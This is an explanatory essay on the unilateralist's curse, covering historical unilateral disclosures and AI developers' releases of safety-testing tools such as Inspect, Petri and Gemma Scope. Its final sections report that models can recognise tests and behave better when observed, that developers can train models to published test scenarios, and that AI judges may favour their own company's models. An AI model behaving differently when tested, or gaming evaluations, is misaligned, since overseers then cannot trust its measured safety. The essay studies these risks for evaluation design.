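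Small groups can do worse than the formula predicts. Guha cites an experiment by Healy and Pate in which volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. People volunteered 51.4% of the time in pairs and 25.9% in groups of six. If they chose independently, about 24% of the pairs had no volunteer, compared with the 6% that the formula predicts. For groups of six, the rate was about 17%, compared with a predicted 19%.

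Goeree and colleagues can explain the pattern by adding random noise to people's choices. Guha instead supposes that some people always prepare for the worst, and so volunteer because they assume that nobody else will. Some people may also like to be the one who helps, and Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) designed an experiment to find them in *Let Me, or Let George?*. Everybody in a group received a $10 bonus except one member, and any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum so that this person would receive most of the bonus too. They had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first volunteer would pay. Somebody who wanted to be the helper would volunteer at once, while somebody who only wanted the other person to get the money had good reason to wait until the last moment.

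Between 15% and 36% of the participants volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the experimenters named those who paid. Bergstrom and colleagues think people like this explain why thousands of programmers have written code for Linux without pay. If 15% of people are eager to help, the chance that a random group contains none of them is 44% for a group of five, 4% for a group of twenty, and practically zero for a community of thousands.

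These results are more reassuring about a small fix to open-source software than about an expensive research program that only five companies could run. Five companies may include no eager volunteer, and a company that answers to investors may behave differently from a student in a laboratory. The sums were also tiny, and when the cost of helping anonymously rose from $1 to $4, the share of participants who refused to help even when nobody else could rose from 21% to 40%.

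### What other actors' silence proves

When nobody else has taken a step, the others may have judged it harmful, or they may merely not have wanted to bear the burden of taking it. How much an actor should trust its own judgment depends heavily on which explanation is correct.

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to take a costly step, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly, like the five researchers judging a paper in the earlier example. A developer with a favorable signal starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the step is good, then learns that the other four have not acted. Let a be the chance that a rival with a favorable signal would have acted, and suppose that no rival would have acted after an unfavorable one.

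A rival stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75a if the step is good and 1 − 0.25a if it is harmful. After four such silences, the odds that the step is good are

3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]⁴.

| Chance that a rival with a favorable signal would have acted | Chance that the step is good, given four silent rivals |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 43.8% |
| 25% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 70.8% |
| 0% | 75.0% |

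The first row is the researchers' case, in which silence reveals four unfavorable signals. If only one in ten rivals with a favorable signal would have borne the cost, the rivals' silence lowers the developer's estimate only from 75% to about 71%. The step remains more likely to be good than harmful as long as a is below about 43%.

The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of a, the chance that a rival with a favorable signal would act. When acting uses up a fifth of the benefit, each of five actors volunteers 33.1% of the time. If a were the same, four silent rivals would reduce the estimate to 57.5%. In a group of twenty, each actor volunteers only 8.1% of the time, and nineteen silent rivals would reduce the estimate to 57.3%. Inaction by a large group is then hardly stronger evidence against a step than inaction by a small one, because each member of the large group had less reason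 to act. These figures are only suggestive, since actors in the volunteer's dilemma are certain that the step is good, and real rivals with imperfect signals would be more hesitant.

Rivals may also share a reason for not acting, such as having the same investors or facing the same shortage of researchers. Suppose the developer thinks this reason is equally likely to deter all of its rivals or none of them. Each rival still has a 50% chance of acting on a favorable signal, as in the second row of the table, but the estimate rises from 43.8% to 69.6%. All four rivals are much more likely to stay silent if the shared reason deterred them than if each judged the step independently, so their silence is mainly evidence about that reason.

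Cost doesn't explain why rivals held back from a step that would make money. If a release would be profitable, rivals that judged it good would probably have gone ahead, so their restraint is strong evidence that they saw a problem. Nor does cost explain the inaction of a rival that examined the step and said it was dangerous, since that rival has given its reason. A developer that already wants to act will be tempted to assume that cost is the only reason others held back, so it should have some independent reason to think the step was too expensive for them.

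### Is AI safety work undersupplied?

The argument for acting alone is strongest when work would benefit many people but companies have little reason to pay for it. There are good theoretical reasons to think some AI safety work is like this, but less direct evidence.

One reason is that people outside a company often bear the harm its products do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The harm to the victims doesn't appear in the developer's costs. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. This is standard economic reasoning about market failure, not an estimate of how much safety work is missing.

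A company may also collect too little of the value its safety work creates for customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots on it. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers. The provider can reduce such accidents for all the agencies by training the model further, and each agency can also train its own version. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but it negotiates with each firm separately and keeps only part of the gain.

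The shortfall can be large. If firms pay by subscription, the provider's share of the gain equals its bargaining power, φ, which lies between 0 and 1. As long as the firms still do some safety training of their own, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize the whole industry's profits. Here ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's safety training carries over to the firms' particular uses. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but they don't reach such a deal when they negotiate separately.

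Tsoy's paper presents a mathematical model and contains no data on what companies spend. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. In the model, the provider may underinvest in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the gains its safety work creates. But competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants to outdo its rivals.

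Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, though they have good reason to refine established methods. A company that explores a new way of controlling AI systems pays the whole cost in advance, and competitors can copy the idea if it works. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, partly because a single insurer owned by the AI companies could fund research for all of them. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in this conclusion, although he states that the company did not fund the paper.

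Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% said that safety research should have more priority, compared with 68% a year earlier. When the question's examples included unfair or biased AI decisions, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The survey supports the claim that many experts see a shortage, but the answers don't establish how large it is, because respondents could ask for more safety research without saying what they would give up for it.

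*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a better guide to what companies do. It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback in training, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only two papers dealt with designing AI systems to be safe from the start, one with deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, and none with the risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on these three topics, and suggested that progress might be slow without outside funding.

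These counts are more than two years old, and they leave out research that companies kept to themselves. A company may hide a useful result from competitors, so a topic with no published papers may still have people working on it. Companies may also be right to neglect a topic if the research is unpromising. The data are therefore consistent with too little research in particular areas, but they don't prove it.

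The main reply is that companies profit from much safety work. Delaney and colleagues list three private benefits: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Trout accepts the point for common accidents. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors, so every company has reason to work on the problem. He doubts this holds for rare catastrophes, because customers seldom reward a company for reducing a risk they never see.

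This reply is convincing for safety work that makes a product better. If a developer's rivals haven't adopted a technique that would clearly improve their products, they may know of a flaw in it. Their inaction is much weaker evidence of a flaw if the technique would mainly reduce a remote risk to outsiders.

An industry can have too little safety research and too many rash releases at the same time. Trout points out that AI companies share a reputation, much as nuclear operators did when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned public opinion against their whole industry. Selfish companies would be tempted to save money on precautions and rely on the care of others. Companies that cared only about the common good could still suffer from the unilateralist's curse, since one overconfident founder could release a dangerous system. A company can therefore have good reason both to pay for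 safety research that nobody else will fund and to wait for others' agreement before releasing a model.

Even when one company supplies the research, others still have to use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. This is expert judgment and isn't based on a count of incidents. If it is right, safety knowledge is a single-best-effort good, because one developer can publish a method for everybody, but its use is closer to a weakest-link good, because that developer can't make a careless rival apply the method.

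## Which good actions would strict deference have prevented?

Bostrom and colleagues "backtest" their own principle of conformity by asking how the past would have gone if everybody had followed it, and they are not sure the world would have been better off. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read the study, and most of them presumably thought that leaking it would do harm. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Under strict deference, even a single objector would have been enough to stop him.

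The paper suggests that the imagined vote might include outsiders as well as the people able to leak the documents, and many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. But outsiders weren't allowed to read the documents, so he would have had to guess what they would think if they knew the contents, and someone who already wants to act can easily guess in his own favor. A stronger defense of the leak is that his colleagues' silence was poor evidence against it, because anyone who leaked the study risked prison. The government did prosecute Ellsberg, though a judge dismissed the charges in 1973.

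Other examples in the paper are harder to judge. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Rotblat at first told nobody that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, but he told colleagues when war broke out, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues, writing more than seventy years after Rotblat's disclosure, think it may be too soon to say whether either disclosure was a mistake.

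### The case that the curse is mostly good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, takes the concession about history much further. It adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did good by acting alone. The essay argues that the urge to conform, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters already strongly discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure in every field. It also argues that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, so anyone who opposes a step should point to the specific harm it would do.

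These examples differ in how well they fit the curse. Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Tubman led people out of slavery, but their opponents were not well-meaning people who had misjudged the common good. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack, so he prevented an action instead of taking one. Semmelweis, who made doctors at a Vienna hospital wash their hands before examining women in labor, fits better because the many colleagues who rejected his findings also wanted their patients to live. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had often taken part in the policies that the Pentagon Papers exposed.

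In the 2016 model, suppose steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, and any of five actors can take them. About 63% of the steps taken are then good, because almost all the good ones go ahead along with 57.8% of the bad ones. Most unilateral actions in history could therefore have turned out well even with the curse at full strength. But among steps that only one of the five favors, about 1 in 150 is good. If lone dissenters have been right much more often than that, their opponents must have been biased, badly informed or repeating one another's mistakes. The essay's examples are good evidence that this happens, but weak evidence about what to do when several careful people have independently judged a step and opposed it.

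Bostrom and colleagues also suspect that people remember the successes more readily than the failures, because the successes may have been rarer but more dramatic. Suppose only 30 of 100 unilateral actions did good, and people remember half of the successes but a tenth of the failures. They will remember 15 successes and 7 failures, and conclude that 68% of such actions did good. But good ideas that people abandoned in deference to others usually leave no record, which creates a bias in the other direction.

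Several commenters reply that technology has changed the stakes. One argues that the inventor of the machine gun only brought it forward a little, whereas an invention today might end human history or make it safe. Another answers that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions, from bronze to gunpowder. But the first commenter's argument can hold even if the present isn't unique. Suppose each action has a 99% chance of producing a benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of doing damage of 200. On average these actions do harm, but a historian who examined 50 of them at random would have a 60% chance of finding no disaster (0.99⁵⁰). A good record is therefore weak evidence that a step is safe when it might cause an irrecoverable loss. Few unilateral actions carry that risk, and someone who objects to a step on these grounds should be able to describe how it would cause such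 a loss.

### The SARS-CoV-2 genome

In early January 2020 several Chinese laboratories had the genome of SARS-CoV-2, and none had made it public. An Associated Press investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), traced when each laboratory got it. The company Vision Medicals had assembled most of the genome by 27 December. Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology decoded it by 2 January. Two more government laboratories and the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had it by 5 January.

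They stayed silent mainly because of an order. TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out* cites a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that on 3 January the National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, forbade anyone to publish information about the disease and told laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over to designated institutions. Officials later gave a different account, saying they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories check one another's results. Shi had a confirmed sequence by 6 January but held it back, partly for a reason of her own. She told Quammen, in *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19*, that the first published genome of the original SARS virus had contained mistakes in 2003, and that she cared more about accuracy than speed.

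Zhang's team had received its sample on 3 January and finished the genome in under 40 hours. On 5 January he submitted it to GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's public database, whose review can take weeks. He also warned health officials that the virus resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. On 11 January his colleague Edward Holmes, of the University of Sydney, phoned to ask permission to publish the genome. Zhang, who was on a plane about to take off, asked for a minute to think, then agreed. Holmes recalls in *Sydney Uni’s Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit* that he had the sequence for 52 minutes before posting it on the website Virological.

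The release mattered immediately for testing, because scientists in Thailand had already found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. It also mattered for vaccines. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* records that the American company Moderna used the GenBank sequence from Zhang's team to build its vaccine around the virus's spike protein. The first human trial began on 16 March, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*, 65 days after Holmes's post.

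How much time Zhang saved is less certain. Three state institutions released their own sequences on 12 January, so his measurable lead was one day. The Associated Press found that they hurried to publish only because he had gone first. But Quammen reports that a team under George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had already submitted sequences to GISAID, an international database of virus genomes, late on 9 January. Zhang saved a day or two if officials were about to release those sequences anyway, and nine days if they would have waited until 20 January, when they confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. The outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, doubling about every four days, so even a short delay could be harmful.

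Ren Lili, a virologist at a state-affiliated institute, had already sent GenBank a sequence on 28 December that was nearly identical to the one it published on 12 January. The submission was incomplete, and GenBank's staff asked for more information three days later but never received it, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. The San Juan Daily Star reports that the reason for this is not publicly known. The virologist Jesse Bloom told the Portland Press Herald that having the sequence two weeks earlier "would have made a tangible difference in quite a few people's lives".

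Strict deference would probably have stopped Zhang, because Shi was still holding her sequence back and the health authorities had forbidden publication. The norm of deferring to existing institutions would also have stopped him, and Bostrom and colleagues admit this norm can mean deferring to biased institutions. A majority-vote norm might have let him go ahead. Three institutions published within a day of his release, which suggests they had feared the authorities more than the consequences of publication, although they also had less to lose once the sequence was out. Shi's worry about accuracy was reasonable, but a scientist can label a sequence provisional and correct it later.

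Zhang suffered for his decision, though accounts differ on how much. Officials ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification" on 12 January, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhang has said the order only required new biosafety protocols, and he denies that the laboratory closed for long. Holmes told ABC17 News that the authorities later barred the laboratory from isolating the virus, and China's CDC forced Zhang out in September 2020. Anyone who foresaw such treatment had a strong reason to stay silent, even if they thought publication would save lives.

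### Horsepox

A published genome can also help people build a virus. This mattered little for SARS-CoV-2, which was already spreading, but it matters much more for smallpox. Vaccination had eliminated the disease by 1980, and the virus officially survives only in secure laboratories in the United States and Russia. In 2016 the Canadian virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting that his team had assembled horsepox, a related virus that does not make people ill, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. *PLOS One* published the paper in January 2018 after two leading journals had rejected it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

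A month later, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of the 100 has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce the smallpox virus. People disputed how much the horsepox synthesis paper would help an attacker. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that only highly experienced people could use it, and that even they would need to do further work, because scientists had developed the tools for a virus that is more similar to horsepox than smallpox is. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*,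 a history from 2026, concludes instead that many molecular biologists could carry out the protocol.

The benefits were also in doubt. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for such a vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, judged that the claimed benefits did not justify the risks. Because Tonix wanted a product, this is also an imperfect example of the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that everyone cares only about the common good.

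It isn't clear how many others had considered making the virus and declined. Experts had thought that synthesizing a virus of this family was infeasible, because the genome is very large and its ends have an awkward hairpin shape. Other laboratories may have held back because they thought the project would fail or had no use for it, so their inaction is weak evidence about whether it was dangerous.

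The decision to publish looks more like the unilateralist's curse, since an author can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it. But a journal can reject a paper for reasons unrelated to security, so the two rejections don't show that two sets of editors thought it too dangerous.

What followed doesn't settle whether Evans was right. One benefit was that the US government and companies that sell synthetic DNA began to consider stricter screening of orders. But Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that press coverage of Evans's paper also spread its implications to people who might misuse them, and that screening did not cover most DNA suppliers. The attention soon faded. When Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, almost nobody reacted, according to Koblentz (2020),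 in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*.

The absence of a smallpox outbreak since 2018 does not show that the decision was right, either. If the paper had added a 1-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak each year, eight years without one would still be more than 99% likely, yet the expected harm could be enormous.

Strict deference would have prevented both the experiment and the paper, but Evans could have deferred to others only on whether to publish the method. He told the WHO about his results fourteen months before he published the method. That disclosure alone could have given governments most of the warning that smallpox was within reach of synthetic biology, without giving everybody the protocol.

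### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent text, and withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Researchers usually shared their models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, describes a largely negative reaction to the decision among academics, some of whom suspected the company wanted publicity.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version had about 1.5 billion. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full version. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back their largest models. If six groups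 had each had a 15.9% chance of releasing a model that large by mistake, there would have been a 65% chance of at least one release, so a shared norm probably contributed to their restraint.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one of the replicators. In his technical post *Addendum*, he reports training a full-sized model in about a week and offers to change course if someone gives him a convincing argument. He had planned to publish the model but decided not to after hearing objections.

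Gokaslan and Cohen, two students at Brown University, and their colleagues released their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication of GPT-2 on 22 August so that others could build on it. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and their own success was evidence that this one wasn't. This fits the unilateralist's curse, since most of those able to release the model waited and one group that disagreed made it available to everyone.

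In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model itself. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and a Cornell survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But the 774-million-parameter version had already scored 6.72, so the final increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

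This suggests that the original fears were exaggerated for 2019, though OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI also thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable, so the result is poor evidence about releasing stronger models, even if it counts against the fears about this one.

Strict deference would have kept the Brown model private until OpenAI changed its mind, a delay of about three months at most. Earlier access might have helped some researchers who wanted to work with the full model, but little would have been lost by waiting, and little was lost through Leahy's restraint. Delaying a good action does little harm if someone else will soon take it anyway. Others were similarly likely to release the genome, but each day of delay did far more harm.

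### What three cases reveal about frequency

The genome case alone refutes the claim that waiting for everyone's agreement is always the safe choice. But the cases can't establish how often acting alone does more good than harm. Even if they were a random sample and had all turned out well, they would be weak evidence, because three unilateral actions chosen at random would all do good one time in eight if only half of all such actions did.

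These cases are also far from a random sample. People argued about horsepox and GPT-2 because somebody had acted, or visibly refused to act, and others objected. Cases where everyone quietly held back are much harder to find. Ren's unpublished sequence, for example, became known years later, after members of Congress pressed health officials for records.

A better estimate would start from a list of decisions that somebody compiled before knowing how they turned out. Journals that screen papers for potential misuse could provide one, because their files should include rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Researchers would still have to estimate the harms and benefits that the rejected papers would have caused if published.

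## Should a developer release safety tools without waiting for others?

A developer that publishes a program for testing AI models takes a smaller risk than Evans took with his method for assembling horsepox, because people can ignore a poor program but nobody can recall a spreading pathogen. Such a program is also close to a single-best-effort good, because one developer can write it and everyone else can download it.

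Some people call it a unilateralist's gift when someone makes others better off by acting alone. Their usual example is open-source software. Anyone can write a better program and give it away, and it is hard to stop them. It is much harder for one person to make everybody's software worse, because users can keep the program they already have.

Suppose several developers each publish a tool, and the tools' values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If users can tell which tool is best and adopt it, they gain 1.16 on average with five developers and 1.54 with ten. More developers therefore help, whereas in the unilateralist's curse more actors make a harmful step more likely. But if users choose at random, their average gain is zero regardless of the number of tools.

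A developer can also need less agreement from others when users are free to decline its tool. If five actors judge as accurately as assumed earlier, one should release a tool over the other four's objections only if the possible benefit is more than about 11 times the possible harm. Suppose a bad tool that everyone relied on would do as much harm as a good tool does good. The benefit would then reach that ratio to the harm if at least 91% of users would recognize a bad tool and ignore it.

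That condition is hard for safety tools to meet. People notice when a spreadsheet program crashes, but a test that misses deception gives the same clean result as a good test of an honest model. Most serious objections to releasing safety tools publicly are about this kind of false reassurance.

Those who describe the gift also admit that open-source software, like other public goods, is undersupplied. Releasing a safety tool may rarely do much damage, but someone has to fund it. The British government, Anthropic and Google funded three of the best-known releases.

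### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released its testing software, Inspect, in spring 2024 (*Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect*). A researcher gives Inspect a set of tasks, a model and a scoring rule. Inspect runs the model on the tasks, scores the results and keeps detailed logs so that others can repeat the test or compare models. It can also confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed environment where the model can run code without reaching other systems. According to AISI, researchers could choose from more than 200 ready-made evaluations by June 2026.

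AISI needed software like Inspect for its own work, so sharing it mainly added the work of supporting other people. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 128 versions of Inspect between April 2024 and September 2025, or about one every four days. These frequent updates make providing Inspect less like deflecting an asteroid, which a country has to do only once. One organization supplied the first version, but more than 240 people have since contributed to the code.

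Others could have supplied a similar tool. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, already had an open-source tool called Vivaria. According to METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, both programs ran AI agents on tasks and let researchers view what the agents had done. Vivaria made it easier for a person to approve an agent's next action, while Inspect was better suited to simple question-and-answer tests. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, had built a third framework for its own use. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this kind of duplication when actors don't coordinate.

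The release was valuable mainly because it gave these groups a common format. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how painful it had been for Apollo to convert tests into its partners' frameworks. Apollo expected switching to take weeks of work and leave it with less control over the design, but it still abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial. METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects. These decisions are better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than download counts, because both organizations gave up software that already worked for them.

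Apollo was skeptical of Inspect at first, but trying it changed Apollo's mind. If AISI had needed Apollo's agreement before releasing Inspect, Apollo would have had to judge the software without having tried it.

### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. In one example, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm discovers that from tomorrow it will be told to push every client into risky investments. An "auditor" model then plays the people in the scenario, invents the files and software, and talks to the model under test. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A "judge" model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user.

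The first version of Petri came out in October 2025 with 111 scenarios. Anthropic tried them on 14 models, using five different models as auditors, which produced 7,770 conversations. It had already developed automated auditors to assess its own models, so much of the work was done before it decided to publish. It also built Petri on Inspect, which AISI had released earlier, so there was less to build. Petri can also save users a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers had spent more than an afternoon building one test from scratch, and recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes.

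Other large developers could probably have published a similar tool, since they test their own models too. AISI could also have done so, because it had the underlying software and the expertise.

AISI is also the main independent user of Petri that Anthropic names. It tried an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The other early users included participants in MATS, a training program for safety researchers, and Anthropic's own fellowship program. Petri originated in those two programs, so their use of it is weaker evidence of demand elsewhere. There is therefore some evidence of outside use, but less than for Inspect.

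Anthropic released a second version of Petri in January 2026. When it released the third later that year, it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also helps develop Inspect. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is hard when one of the companies being tested controls the tool.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope helps researchers study what happens inside Gemma, Google's family of models with public weights. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated topics, which makes its activity hard to interpret. One suspected cause is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions to store them in, so the concepts overlap (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

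A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the list of numbers x that represents the model's activity at one point and computes a longer list,

c = ReLU(Mx + b).

The autoencoder learns the matrix M and the vector b during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps most entries in c at zero, and researchers hope that each remaining entry will correspond to one recognizable concept. A second step reconstructs x from c, which lets researchers measure how much information the translation loses. Gemma Scope uses a variant that sets every number below a learned threshold to zero.

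In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a larger one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the collection to all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This required Google DeepMind to store about 110 petabytes of data and, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, to train more than a trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

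Gemma's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could have trained these autoencoders. Few could afford to, and Lieberum and colleagues say that research outside industry is limited because of the high cost. Another AI company could have paid, but it would have gained little from explaining a competitor's model. These reasons are enough to explain why others didn't act, so their inaction is very weak evidence that the release was a bad idea.

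Delaney and colleagues consider this kind of research relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some research on resisting attacks, which could teach attackers how to defeat a model's defenses. A developer should therefore check what a tool reveals before assuming it is harmless.

Outside researchers use Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, from May 2026, uses it to study what happens when developers train a model further on examples of good answers. This is evidence that the release helped research, but it doesn't show that the release made any AI system safer.

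### When developers know the test

A developer that knows the test scenarios can train its model to score well on them without making it safer in general. People who trust those scores are then worse off than if there had been no test. Petri is more exposed to this problem than Inspect, because Inspect runs whatever tests its users write, including secret ones.

The best response to the risk that developers will train to a published test is to release the software but hold back some of the scenarios. Suppose a model passes every public scenario but would misbehave in 10% of new ones. Thirty private scenarios would expose at least one failure 96% of the time. If the model would misbehave in only 1% of new scenarios, thirty would expose a failure just 26% of the time, and a tester would need 299 for a 95% chance. A small private set can therefore reveal that a developer has trained heavily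 to the test, but it would probably miss rare failures.

Somebody other than the developer has to keep the private scenarios, or the developer can train on those too. If the tester explains a failure, that helps the developer fix the model, but the scenario is no longer private and the tester must write a replacement. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Publishing only part of the test lets critics examine the method without giving developers all the questions.

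Test scenarios can also enter training data by accident, because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web. Test publishers can put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out, but this works only if developers check for the string. A model trained on the scenarios may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

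Models can recognize tests they have never seen. Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a sample of real conversations with chatbots. In one scenario the messages were dated 2024, from which a newer model could infer that the situation was not real.

To make tests harder for models to recognize, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used more believable scenarios and a separate model that rejected unrealistic moves by the auditor. These changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But Anthropic counted only cases in which a model said in its reasoning that it was in a test, and had no concrete evidence about models that noticed without saying so. The changes also hid some temptations so well that several models missed them, which makes a model appear safer than it is.

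The third version has an optional addition called Dish, which runs tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Anthropic has also added 70 new scenarios and invited outsiders to contribute more. New scenarios help until developers have trained on them, and developers can train on the contributed ones because they are submitted through a public website. Private scenarios are therefore still necessary.

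All of these problems would exist even if developers kept their tests private. A company can train a model to pass its own secret tests, and outsiders would be less likely to notice. The strongest argument against a public tool is that customers or regulators may give its scores too much weight. Anthropic warns that Petri is not mainly a benchmark and doesn't replace careful human review, but others may still use it to rank models.

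### Reputation and shared blind spots

A company may release a safety tool because it wants to look responsible. Google DeepMind described Gemma Scope 2 as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. But size measures the resources the company used, and a smaller release might reduce risk more.

But a selfish motive doesn't make a tool less useful. Reputation can even help solve undersupply, because it rewards a company for work that mostly benefits others. Pursuing it does harm if a company publishes impressive tools instead of doing less visible work that matters more, or if a release persuades regulators to relax. Outsiders can check for this by asking whether anyone has used the tool to find a problem, and whether a developer then changed or delayed a model. Adoption by Apollo and METR is good evidence that Inspect saves testers time, but it doesn't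 show whether either of these things has happened.

A widely used safety tool also creates a risk, since everyone who relies on it may miss the same thing. Suppose two organizations test a model separately, and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous behavior. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If they switch to a better shared test that misses it 10% of the time, they do slightly worse, because whenever the test misses the behavior, both organizations do. The shared test is still a large improvement if the second organization would otherwise have run no test.

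This matters more when groups share more of their testing setup. Two groups that use Inspect can write completely different tests, although a fault in the software could affect both. If they use Petri's standard scenarios and the same judge, they also share the tests and the scoring. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favored models from their own company. GPT-5, for instance, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic averaged the scores of five judges in its first trial, and it advises users to adapt the scenarios and read a sample of transcripts themselves.

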